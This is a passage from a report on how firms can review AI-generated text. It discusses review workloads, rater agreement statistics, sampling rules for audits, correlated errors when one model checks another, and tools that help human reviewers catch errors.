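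The percentages are estimates from a commentary, not measurements, but writers using AI can still produce reports faster than reviewers can read them. If an author generates a report every half hour and each takes three hours to review, four hours of work creates three full working days of review. A firm that doesn't add reviewers is in effect choosing to have them read a smaller share of the output.

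Hospital records show that AI drafts can add to the work of the staff who review them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the records of 75 health professionals in New York whose software drafted a reply to every patient message. They used 19.4 percent of the drafts. The software also drafted replies to the 80 percent of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to look at for no benefit. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes a Dartmouth analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, which found that drafts often lacked clinical context and could add to doctors' editing.

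None of these studies tested how time pressure affects the catch rate, which would require giving randomly chosen reviewers less time for the same documents. Liu and colleagues gave everyone the same 15 minutes, and they acknowledge that some of the copying they saw may have been a way to manage time.

Two AI systems with nearly the same accuracy can require a firm to do different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76 percent, one needed human review of 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent. At 10,000 outputs a month, that is a difference of 960 reviews.

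### When reviewers disagree about toxicity

Toxicity, unlike an arithmetic error, depends partly on the reader. Raters may apply different definitions, imagine different contexts or make careless mistakes, and their beliefs also affect their ratings. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, found that raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. Averaging ratings can cancel out careless mistakes, but it can't resolve disagreements that stem from raters' beliefs.

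Raw agreement makes raters look more consistent than they are when most texts are harmless. Suppose two reviewers each label the same 100 replies.

| | Second reviewer: toxic | Second reviewer: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: toxic | 5 | 5 |
| First reviewer: harmless | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 replies. But each calls 10 percent toxic, so if they had labelled at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on "toxic" 1 percent of the time and on "harmless" 81 percent, or 82 percent in total. Cohen's kappa measures how far they exceed this chance agreement. If *a* is the observed agreement and *c* the chance agreement, kappa is (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), here (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

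If half the replies had been toxic and the reviewers had still agreed on 90, with each flagging five that the other didn't, kappa would have been 0.80. A firm therefore shouldn't compare kappas from sets with very different shares of toxic text. In the programming study, two of the researchers sorted participants' messages and tests into categories. They agreed on 75 percent, with a weighted kappa, which counts some disagreements as worse than others, of 0.63.

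Kappa doesn't measure whether reviewers are right. Two reviewers who both overlook the remark about older customers agree perfectly. If eight of the bank's ten raters are under 40 and see nothing wrong, the majority will rate the remark harmless even if both older raters object. As with the cancerous cells, adding more raters who miss the same problem makes the wrong verdict harder to overturn.

The bank should choose reviewers based on what it wants to know. To find out whether a letter will insult customers, it should ask people like those who will receive it, and keep their individual answers as well as the average. To find out whether the letter breaks the bank's own rules, it should ask people who know the rules. The bank also has to decide how many objections are enough to stop a text, which is a policy decision that cannot be derived from agreement statistics.

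### What reading abuse does to reviewers

People who review abusive material for long periods can develop intrusive memories, anxiety, poor sleep and emotional numbness. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit over post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions among its American content moderators. Many of them had watched graphic videos, and text may affect reviewers differently.

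Most people who review business documents will see little abuse, but some may see much more because of how their firm divides the work. Suppose 2 percent of texts are toxic, and an automated check flags 70 percent of those and 1 percent of the harmless ones. A reviewer who reads only flagged texts will find that nearly three in five are toxic, compared with one in fifty in a random sample. Becoming numb to abuse is a problem for the firm as well as the reviewer, because a person who has stopped reacting to insults may also stop flagging them.

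### The case for leaving it to machines

Advocates of automation can cite the figures above. People miss most planted errors while feeling confident in their reviews, disagree with each other, and may be harmed by the work. Unlike models, they also get bored when they review hundreds of documents.

Automated labeling can also be more accurate than human labeling, and far cheaper. *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with online workers at labeling tweets and news articles for things like topic and stance. ChatGPT was more accurate by about 25 percentage points on average, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Labels from two runs of ChatGPT also matched more often than labels from two trained annotators. Models have improved a great deal since then.

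AI reviewers now catch many factual errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 177 errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers. The strongest AI reviewers, including structured versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Code, caught between 57 and 73 percent of the subtle ones. The physicians and programmers above did much worse, but on different tasks, so the results aren't directly comparable. Catch rates also don't measure how many sound passages a reviewer wrongly flags.

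Results depend heavily on which models and which people are compared. Two specialised open models in the same test caught under 5 percent of errors, even when the errors were blatant. Low-paid online workers are easy to outperform, but *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi et al., 2025) found that professional video reviewers were more accurate than models, though they cost much more. Consistency helps only when the check is right. A model that doesn't recognise a polite stereotype may pass it in every letter the bank sends, whereas a tired reviewer misses it only on some days.

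The advocates are probably right about sorting large volumes of text against a clear written policy, where a firm that can afford only a hurried human reader would often do better with a good model. Their case is weaker when the evidence lies outside the text, as it did when the bank's manager remembered angry phone calls and when Chris Rudge knew what his colleague had and hadn't written.

### Do people and machines miss the same things?

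When a firm already uses an automated check, the value of adding a human reviewer depends less on how many errors she catches than on which ones. Suppose the check misses 30 of 100 toxic passages, and the reviewer working alone would miss 40. If her misses are unrelated to the check's, about 12 passages get past both. If she catches all 30 that the check misses, none do. If she misses all 30, she adds nothing, even though she catches 60 of the 100 on her own.

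People and automated toxicity checks often make different errors. A reader sees immediately that a notice about a gay and lesbian film festival is harmless, so people are good at clearing that kind of false positive. They also know things about the recipient that the software doesn't. People and software are more likely to make the same error with polite insults, because a reader who doesn't share the relevant background may also miss the hint.

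Medical notes offer some evidence on factual errors. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up consultations, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Speech recognition produces many mistakes that look odd on the page, such as a wrong word that sounds like the right one, so a person who was in the room has a good chance of noticing them. According to the same paper, omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

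*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* suggests that reviewers may miss omissions partly because they often leave out the same information themselves. The study found one invention in 50 AI drafts, a splint and dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. The drafts also contained six omissions. The same physicians had written 36 notes by hand for those cases, and 21 of them left out the item missing from the AI draft.

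The researchers point out that the omitted items may not have mattered much. But a reviewer is unlikely to notice that a draft omits something she wouldn't have thought to include herself. The bank's manager would likely notice that the summary leaves out the customer who saw another person's statements only if she would have looked for such a complaint among the 2,000.

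## Which outputs should a person review?

A business that generates text faster than its staff can check it has to choose which texts they read. The usual options are to review everything, only flagged texts, texts that score near the threshold, texts for high-stakes uses, or a random sample of the texts that passed.

To compare these rules, suppose a firm produces 10,000 documents a month, of which 200 are toxic and 1,000 contain a factual error. Its automated check flags 70 percent of the toxic documents and 1 percent of the rest. Of the 60 toxic documents it misses, 25 score just below the threshold. Factual errors are equally common in every group of documents. The table shows what would reach a reviewer under each rule, though the reviewer would miss some of the problems.

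| Rule | Documents read | Toxic ones among them | Factual errors among them | Does it show how many toxic documents pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 200 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Flagged only | 238 | 140 | 24 | No |
| Just below the threshold | 500 | 25 | 50 | Only for those scores |
| High-stakes uses | 500 | 10 | 50 | Only for those uses |
| Random sample of passes | 500 | 3 | 50 | Yes, roughly |

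Reading every document at ten minutes each would take nearly 1,700 hours, the work of about 11 full-time reviewers. If a firm requires this but has only two reviewers, they will give each document only a hurried glance.

Reading only the flagged documents is an efficient way to find toxicity, since more than half of them are toxic. But it finds no more factual errors than reading 238 documents picked at random. The threshold rule has the same weakness. The imaginary bank's complaint summary, which reported a false trend and left out a complaint, scored 0.02, so neither rule would have sent it to a person for review.

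Under the high-stakes rule, someone would have read the summary regardless of its score, because managers were going to act on it. Reviewers who follow this rule find no more errors per document than they would in a random sample, but the errors they find matter more.

### What flagged texts can't show

A firm that reads only flagged texts can't learn its toxicity check's false-negative rate, the share of toxic texts that pass. It therefore can't tell whether its check misses many more toxic texts than another firm's.

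| | Check catches 70% of toxic texts | Check catches 10% of toxic texts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, flagged | 140 | 140 |
| Harmless, flagged | 98 | 98 |
| Toxic, passed | 60 | 1,260 |
| Harmless, passed | 9,702 | 8,502 |

Reviewers at both firms see only the first two rows, which are identical. Each firm can report that 59 percent of flags were correct but cannot tell which kind of check it has. Adding reviewers or reading more carefully would not help, because the missing information is in texts that nobody reviews.

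### Texts near the threshold

Reviewing borderline scores makes sense if the check is less certain about the texts it gets wrong. Bachar, Levi and colleagues tested this with language models that moderated content in *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026). A simple version of the rule sent a text to people when the model gave its two most likely answers nearly equal probabilities. The researchers also trained a separate predictor to estimate whether the model was wrong, using those probabilities, the model's stated confidence, and whether it had called the evidence or the policy inconclusive.

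On English texts labelled by GPT-4o-mini, the simple rule sent 331 items to people for review, while the predictor sent 148. The test contained 150 errors, and the published scores imply that either method would have sent people about 100 to 120 of them. The predictor therefore more than halved the number of items to review, with little loss in errors found. Results were mixed on a harder set of videos, where the predictor did no better than the simple rule for three of nine models.

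The reported dollar savings are less reliable because the formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice. It leaves out the loss the error would have caused, then subtracts that loss from the total. With this formula, the predictor cuts the cost for GPT-4o-mini from $132 to $38, compared with $127 for no review. Without the double counting, using the predictor would have cost about as much as no review.

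This is less discouraging than it sounds, because the researchers assumed that a review costs 64 percent as much as a missed error. If people always catch the errors they are sent, a review pays for itself only when the chance of an error is above 64 percent. If a missed error costs a firm 100 times as much as a review, the break-even chance is 1 percent, so the firm should review many texts about which the model is fairly confident.

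### 124,757 conversations on GitHub

*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026) combined targeted review with a random audit of conversations the reviewers had not read. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code and discuss problems with it, toxicity is often condescending or dismissive rather than openly abusive, which makes it hard for models to detect. On a test set labelled by people, Nemotron-3-Super, a model with 120 billion parameters, correctly classified all 696 harmless conversations but missed half of the 202 toxic ones.

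The researchers used a much smaller model, Ministral, to label each conversation as toxic or not and, in the same step, to score it from 0 to 10 on eight features, such as escalation, subtle criticism and hostility towards a person. A second program, the validator, used these scores to predict whether the label was wrong. It was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers trained it on the 898 conversations, where they knew which labels were wrong.

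The validator was compared with simpler ways of choosing conversations for people to review. It was tested on conversations that were not used to train it. The third column is calculated from the published percentages.

| How conversations were chosen | Sent to people | Wrong labels among them | Share of wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stated confidence | 15 | 6 | 14% |
| Disagreement with a second model | 87 | 4 | 5% |
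| Validator | 80 | 54 | 69% |

The first row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because the confidence scores came from a separate prompt that seems to have produced about 42 wrong labels instead of 78. Still, Ministral was usually confident when it was wrong. Reviewing only the labels with a confidence score of 7 out of 10 or lower would have found none of its errors.

Choosing conversations to review by where the second model, Qwen3-14B, disagreed with Ministral worked worse than choosing at random. Picking 87 conversations at random would have found about 10 percent of the wrong labels, twice as many as the disagreements did. Since there were only two possible labels, Qwen must have repeated about 74 of Ministral's 78 mistakes. Ministral was right in most of the cases where they disagreed.

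The validator relied mostly on escalation and subtle criticism, and hardly at all on hostility towards a person. Ministral could detect insults, so its errors were mainly in conversations that grew tense without them. Another setting would have found 86 percent of the wrong labels, but people would have had to review about 160 conversations instead of 80. The extra 80 reviews would have found only about 13 more errors.

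Rahman and colleagues then applied the system to 124,757 conversations from 340 projects. The validator flagged 1,874 of them, or 1.5 percent. Two of the researchers reviewed these in about 16 hours, or roughly half a minute per conversation. They changed 169 labels, 155 from non-toxic to toxic and 14 from toxic to non-toxic, which raised the number of conversations labelled toxic from 805 to 946. On a shared set of 200 conversations, their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.78.

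Only 9 percent of the flagged conversations had a wrong label, compared with 68 percent in the test, probably because 22 percent of the test conversations were toxic but less than 1 percent of the full collection were. A firm that tests a selection rule on a set with a lot of toxic text can expect a similar drop when it applies the rule to ordinary documents. The reviewers also saw Ministral's label and explanation before deciding, so they may have accepted some wrong labels they would have rejected if they had read the conversation first.

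### One toxic conversation in ten

To find out what the validator had missed, Rahman and colleagues randomly sampled conversations it had not flagged, choosing 4,800 that Ministral had labelled non-toxic and 200 that it had labelled toxic. Four of the 4,800 were toxic, and seven of the 200 were harmless. From these results, they estimate that 99.9 percent of all the final labels are correct.

That figure is not very informative about toxicity, because toxic conversations are so rare that calling every conversation harmless would have been about 99.2 percent accurate. The researchers do not calculate what share of toxic conversations the whole process missed, but their audit allows a rough estimate.

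Four in 4,800 is 0.083 percent. The validator left about 122,100 conversations that Ministral had labelled non-toxic, so at that rate about 100 of them were probably toxic. The 95 percent confidence interval for the rate is 0.023 to 0.213 percent, or roughly 30 to 260 conversations. Adding the 100 missed conversations to the 946 labelled toxic gives about 1,050, so the process missed about 10 percent of toxic conversations, with a range of about 3 to 22 percent.

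Ministral alone would have missed both the 155 toxic conversations that the reviewers found and the 100 or so that they never saw, about a quarter of the total. By reading 1.5 percent of the conversations, the reviewers found around 60 percent of the toxic ones that the model had missed, which was well worth the 16 hours it took.

The model's misses were more common in longer discussions, so the measured link between toxicity and length became 2.5 times as strong after people corrected the labels. A firm that compared departments or products using uncorrected labels could draw a similarly distorted conclusion.

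### How many passes to audit

A firm can learn something useful by reviewing a few hundred texts, though Rahman and colleagues audited thousands of conversations. If 1 percent of the texts that pass the automated check are toxic, a random sample of 300 of them has about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of containing no toxic text. A reviewer who finds none in 300 can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent.

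More generally, if the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* texts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a sample of 150 texts contains none, the limit is about 2 percent. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, recommend the rule to lawyers who need to check that software hasn't discarded relevant documents.

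If the reviewer does find toxic texts, the limit rises.

| Toxic texts found | Upper limit with 300 passes | Upper limit with 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.8% |

The limits hardly depend on how many texts the firm produces. A random sample of 300 is about as informative for a million texts as for 10,000. The sample has to be random, so the firm can't just use the first 300 texts from a Monday.

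Even if at most 1 percent of passes are toxic, the check can miss a large share of toxic documents. The firm in the first table has 9,762 passes, and 1 percent of those is 98 toxic documents. Since its check flagged 140, the check could still be missing 41 percent of toxic documents after a clean sample of 300. To be confident that the check catches at least 90 percent, the firm would need a clean sample of about 1,900.

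Lawyers make the same mistake when they treat a low rate of relevant documents among those discarded as proof that they found nearly everything. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, software searches 500,000 documents, about 10,000 of which are relevant. A sample of 1,500 discarded documents contains ten relevant ones, or 0.67 percent. More than 99 percent of the sample was correctly discarded, but the software has found only about 67 percent of the relevant documents, and the sample is consistent with anything from 41 to 83 percent.

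The rate of factual errors is easier to estimate because such errors are more common. If 30 of the 300 passes contain one, the true rate is probably between about 7 and 14 percent, which is precise enough to plan with. But checking the facts as well as the language takes the reviewer much longer.

The rule of three also assumes that the reviewer notices every toxic text in the sample. If she notices only half, finding none in a sample of 300 puts the rate below about 2 percent rather than 1 percent. The result applies only to the period the sample came from, so the firm should draw a new sample when the vendor updates the check.

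A single sample can also miss problems in a small part of the output. If 2 percent of the bank's letters are in Hindi, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them. The bank would need to sample its Hindi letters separately, which statisticians call stratified sampling.

### Auditing what reviewers cleared

People can also wrongly clear texts that the check has flagged, and an audit of the texts that passed the check won't find those mistakes. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes an example from the law firm Redgrave. A team of 24 reviewers searched 45,004 documents from an opioid case for relevant ones, helped by software that learned from their decisions. A sample of the documents that the software had set aside contained nothing relevant, so the software reported that the team had found 100 percent of the relevant documents. An expert then read a random sample from the whole collection without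 knowing how the team had classified each document, and that sample put the estimated share at 64 percent.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example in which sampling only the unread documents suggests that a review found 76 percent of the relevant ones, while sampling every group puts the figure at 37 percent. Most of the difference comes from relevant documents that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. The software's audit didn't cover these documents, and the software had also learned from the reviewers' mistakes. The article's author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks on what the other side hands over, but American judges have also insisted on sampling every group in cases about Uber and insulin prices.

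For a firm with a toxicity check, this means auditing some of the flagged texts that its reviewers cleared as well as the texts that passed. Like the Redgrave expert, the auditor shouldn't know the earlier decision. At Rahman and colleagues' rate of half a minute per conversation, a second person could reread 100 cleared texts for abusive language in less than an hour.

### Using one model to check another

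Another way to save hours is to have a second model review the outputs. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that some British business leaders already do this. In a survey by the research company GWI that the article cites, 56 percent of leaders said they had made a major decision based on an AI insight that turned out to be wrong or misleading. The survey doesn't show whether checking with a second model would have prevented those decisions.

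The main objection is that models tend to make the same mistakes, as Ministral and Qwen did. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the one that 100 people chose most often.

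All nine models were wrong about 51 of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, there would have been fewer than one such pair. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, far below the 99.99 percent that independent errors would have produced.

Kohli converts the overlap into a number of effective votes, *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*), where *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between the errors of two models. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation would never raise that number above about 2.6.

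Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli chose many pairs that people disagreed about. The models are also no longer the best available. But the effective number of votes stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 on three other tests, including one where the panel was right 93 percent of the time, so greater accuracy did not make the models more independent.

Using a different type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models made many of the same errors as models built specifically for making decisions. Passing items from one kind to the other improved results only slightly.

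Having the same model recheck its work can be even less useful. In *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026), a model sorted research papers by relevance, then used extra information to recheck those it seemed unsure about, which were 22 percent of the papers on average. It changed none of its decisions. A model may also give high scores to clinical text from its own model family because it can't detect errors that the family tends to make, according to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026).

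A different model can still find real problems, but most of the problems it reports are false. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared models reviewing their own output with models reviewing another's. Only 25 percent of the problems raised in self-review were real, and 28 percent of those raised by a different model. Of the real problems, 70 percent of those found by a different model were major or critical, compared with 55 percent in self-review. But a different model was also more likely to call its false findings serious, and a person reading its findings would have to dismiss nearly three false ones for each real one.

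Using several models works better when they don't all answer the same question in the same way. The validator in the GitHub study worked because it checked for signs that a conversation was confusing instead of checking for toxicity again. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) had models judge content from different assigned perspectives and compared their reasons as well as their conclusions. The pattern of the models' disagreement was better than the amount alone at identifying items that people also disagreed about. Much of this advantage depended on the different perspectives, and the method has not yet been tried with human reviewers.

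A bank could apply the same idea by letting the second model query the complaints database instead of only rereading the summary.

Models may also be good at checking people. In the Redgrave study, an AI tool found 88 percent of the relevant documents, while the human team found 64 percent. The tool took 18 hours of one lawyer's time instead of 1,123 hours, but it also flagged more irrelevant documents. When the researchers showed the expert the tool's reasoning on 151 documents he had marked irrelevant, he changed his mind about ten and called six others borderline. Cameron points out that no second expert judged whether the tool had corrected him or merely persuaded him.

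### Dividing 200 hours between three levels of risk

A firm with a fixed number of review hours should spend them where they prevent the most harm. The expected harm prevented per hour is *phr* / *t*, where *p* is the probability that the text contains an error, *h* is the harm the error would do, *r* is the probability that the reviewer catches and corrects it, and *t* is the number of hours the review takes.

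Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a similar formula on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half the answers contained planted errors. Given a limit of 144 reviews, ranking answers by risk of error alone selected about 142 wrong ones, 43 of which could be corrected from the available evidence. Nearly all the answers the formula selected were also wrong, but about 102 of them could be corrected.

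The formula also left unread all 60 answers that exaggerated how widely a finding applied, because these were hard to fix. By the researchers' own severity weights, more harm remained than under the simpler ranking. The test involved no people, however, and a human reviewer who can't fix an error can still act on it, for example by withholding the document. A firm that uses the formula should therefore count a rejected document as a success.

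The risk of harm depends more on how people will use a text than on what it says. A summary of complaints carries little risk if an analyst uses it to decide which complaints to read first, but a high risk if managers use it to move staff. The bank should ask who could be hurt by an error, whether it could undo the damage, and whether anyone else would notice in time. It should raise a document's risk level when someone finds a new use for it.

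Suppose the bank produces 10,000 AI-generated texts a month and has 200 hours to review them. It could divide the hours as follows.

| Level of risk | Texts a month | What people review | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: management reports, decisions on compensation | 100 | All 100, against their sources | 60 | 100 |
| Medium: other letters to customers | 1,900 | 150 flagged or near the threshold | 10 | 25 |
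| | | 300 random passes | 10 | 50 |
| Low: internal notes | 8,000 | 200 flagged, for language only | 1.5 | 5 |
| | | 300 random passes | 4 | 20 |

Reviewers spend half of their hours on 1 percent of the texts. They should read the high-risk and flagged texts before anyone uses them, but they can read the random samples later. If they find no toxic texts in a sample of 300, they can estimate that the rate of toxicity at that sample's level is below about 1 percent.

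The bank should judge this division of review time by the harm it prevents per hour, not by the number of errors reviewers find. Suppose they find 10 factual errors in the high-risk texts, 9 in the medium-risk sample and 3 in the low-risk sample, or 0.10, 0.18 and 0.15 errors per hour. If a high-risk error does 20 times as much harm as a low-risk one, and a medium-risk error does 5 times as much, the harm prevented per hour is equivalent to 2.0, 0.9 and 0.15 low-risk errors. High-risk review then prevents the most harm per hour, although it finds the fewest errors per hour. An additional hour would do little at the high level, where people already read everything, unless they need longer for each text. It would do more good on medium-risk letters than on internal notes.

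If the bank had to cut 15 hours, it could reduce the low-risk sample from 300 texts a month to 75. If reviewers found no problems in those 75, the bank could conclude only that the problem rate was below about 4 percent. It could combine four months of samples to reach 300, as long as the model, the check and the kinds of text had not changed. Dropping the sample would save another five hours but leave the bank with no estimate of what gets through in 80 percent of its texts.

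## How should a person review AI-generated analysis?

The imaginary bank can spare an hour to review each management report, including its one-page summary of 2,000 complaints. Reading all the complaints would take days, so the manager has to decide what to check. Researchers have tested several aids for reviewers, such as highlighting doubtful passages, showing the sources beside the text, and making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Some considerably raised the share of errors that reviewers caught, but one nearly halved it.

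### Highlighted errors at Accenture

The test most like the bank's task took place at the consulting firm Accenture. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, written by the researchers who ran the test, business research professionals there had 70 hours to write executive summaries of two company profiles. They received ChatGPT's text for each one, along with the prompt, and could use as much of it as they liked. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) reports 140 participants.

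The text had up to three kinds of highlighting. Purple marked passages that matched the prompt and the firm's databases or public sources. Orange marked statements that might be untrue. Blue marked items from the prompt that ChatGPT had left out, listed below the text. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions.

| | No highlighting | Errors and omissions | All three kinds |
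|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions found | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first summary | – | Not significant | 43% |
| Extra time, second summary | – | Not significant | 61% |

People without highlighting also missed more errors than people with it, by 31 percent in the first summary and 10 percent in the second. These figures are hard to interpret because the article doesn't say how many errors either group missed. If people with highlighting missed 20 errors in 100, people without it missed about 26, so the catch rates were 80 and 74 percent. If people with highlighting missed 60, the catch rates were 40 and 21 percent. The result for omissions is clearer, since the share found roughly tripled.

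The researchers recommend highlighting only errors and omissions because it took no significant extra time. But each group had fewer than 50 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate delay.

Renée Richardson Gosline, a behavioural scientist at MIT who worked on the experiment, describes the highlights as beneficial friction, which MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* defines as "cognitive and procedural speed bumps" that a firm deliberately adds to its work. But the highlights also showed people where to look, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of slowing them down. People who saw all three kinds of highlight took much longer than those who saw two but found no more omissions, which suggests that the information helped more than the delay.

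Participants felt no better at spotting errors, and all three groups gave virtually the same answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* quotes Gosline's view that this suggests overconfidence. Another explanation is that the participants were right, because the highlights had found the errors for them and they may have learned little that would help with an unmarked text.

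Accenture has an interest in the result. It developed the tool, and the participants were its employees. Chakraborty, its chief responsible AI officer, was writing in a series that Fortune labels as commentary from a sponsor. The tool was also hypothetical. People helped produce the highlights, so a fully automatic version might miss more errors and mark more correct statements as doubtful.

### Errors that the tool does not mark

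The researchers planted some errors without highlighting them, but the article doesn't report how many of them each group caught. The omission matters because a reviewer may treat unmarked text as safe, as the mammography readers seem to have done with unmarked X-rays.

*GenAudit* (2024) reports a similar overall gain from a working tool that marks likely errors in a summary and shows the relevant evidence from the source. People checking summaries of news articles under a time limit found 62.2 percent of the planted errors on their own and 79.4 percent with the tool. Despite the higher average, they could have found fewer of the errors that the tool missed than they would have without it.

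Suppose a reviewer at a bank, working alone, catches 62 percent of errors of every kind. She then gets a tool that marks 70 of every 100 errors. She catches 90 percent of the marked errors but only 40 percent of the rest, because she looks at them less closely. Out of every 100 errors, she now catches 75 instead of 62, but the number of unmarked errors she catches falls from about 19 to 12. The bank is better off if all errors do equal harm, but it may be worse off if the tool marks wrong dates and misses privacy breaches.

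Some people check claims beyond those that software highlights. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people checked articles based on data, using software that picked out claims. They selected 88 claims that the AI had detected and added 73 of their own. Two participants investigated only claims the AI had detected, and they reached fewer verdicts than anyone else. The study had no group without the software, so it can't show whether the highlighting drew attention away from other claims. A cautious firm could have reviewers note their own doubts before they turn the highlighting on.

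Marking omissions is also harder for the bank than it was for Accenture. ChatGPT's text was supposed to include the items in the prompt, so it was clear what counted as an omission. A one-page summary of 2,000 complaints has to leave out almost everything, so a tool that listed every omission would be useless.

### Showing the evidence or arguing for the answer

Reviewers can check a claim against the whole source, against passages that software has picked out, or against another model's explanation. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared these options. In the study, 162 members of the public judged AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals, and each person saw only one kind of support. On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong.

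| Support | Seconds per correct judgement | Judgements that were correct | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 86% | 74% |
| Three retrieved passages | 33 | 83% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 81% | 40% |

The last column is an estimate from the published averages. If 30 percent of answers are wrong, the catch rate is ½ + (*c* − *a*) / 0.6, where *c* is the share of judgements that were correct and *a* is the share of answers that people accepted. People with the AI explanation accepted 86.5 percent of the answers, but still judged most of them correctly because most answers were right. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, so a firm that measured only overall accuracy would probably have chosen the explanations, which were the fastest option.

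The researchers had instructed the model to justify every answer, right or wrong. It sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong, but evidently not often enough. Retrieved passages had the smaller drawback of leading people to reject some correct answers. For lists and summaries, people were significantly more accurate with the full article than with the AI explanation, and their accuracy with the passages fell in between. The bank's manager could therefore use retrieved passages to check a name or date, but she would need the wider record to check a finding about all the complaints.

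Highlighting errors helped reviewers while AI explanations did harm, even though both give the reviewer another system's opinion. A likely reason is that reviewers check a figure marked as doubtful but are less inclined to check one after reading an argument that it is right.

Explanations can help when they make checking much easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments in which 731 people had to choose the true exit from a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and a wrong route passed through a wall.

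The drawn route made no detectable difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit in small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in large ones, where solving the maze alone took much more work. A written list of turns, such as "left, up, right", did not help, because following it was nearly as tedious as solving the maze. In another version, the route changed colour after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit.

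For the bank, a paragraph explaining why card complaints fell is like the list of turns. A table of monthly totals, each linked to the complaints it counts, is more like the drawn route. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes software that works this way, using blue for data that support a claim and red for any inconsistency.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also found that people accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus for a correct one rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. This suggests that incentives affect how carefully people check, so a bank that rewards its reviewers for speed may undo the benefit of a good tool.

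Some evidence also supports linking to sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that clickable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones. Their finding that contradictions make people more cautious is less certain. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and the contradictions arose naturally, so something else about those three questions might explain the result. Reading for contradictions takes little effort, but it wouldn't catch the error in the bank's summary, which doesn't contradict itself.

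Putting evidence next to an answer doesn't guarantee that people will use it well. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 560 people rate the accuracy of AI answers from 1 to 5. Some saw three web search results beside each answer, some ran a search themselves, and the rest saw only the answer.

| Type of answer | No search results | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
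| True | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Slightly false | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Very false | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search lowered ratings of false answers by a similar amount, but only people who searched for themselves rated true answers higher. Even with search results, people on average rated slightly false answers well above the middle of the scale, although about nine in ten results contained a correct answer.

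### Thinking before seeing the answer

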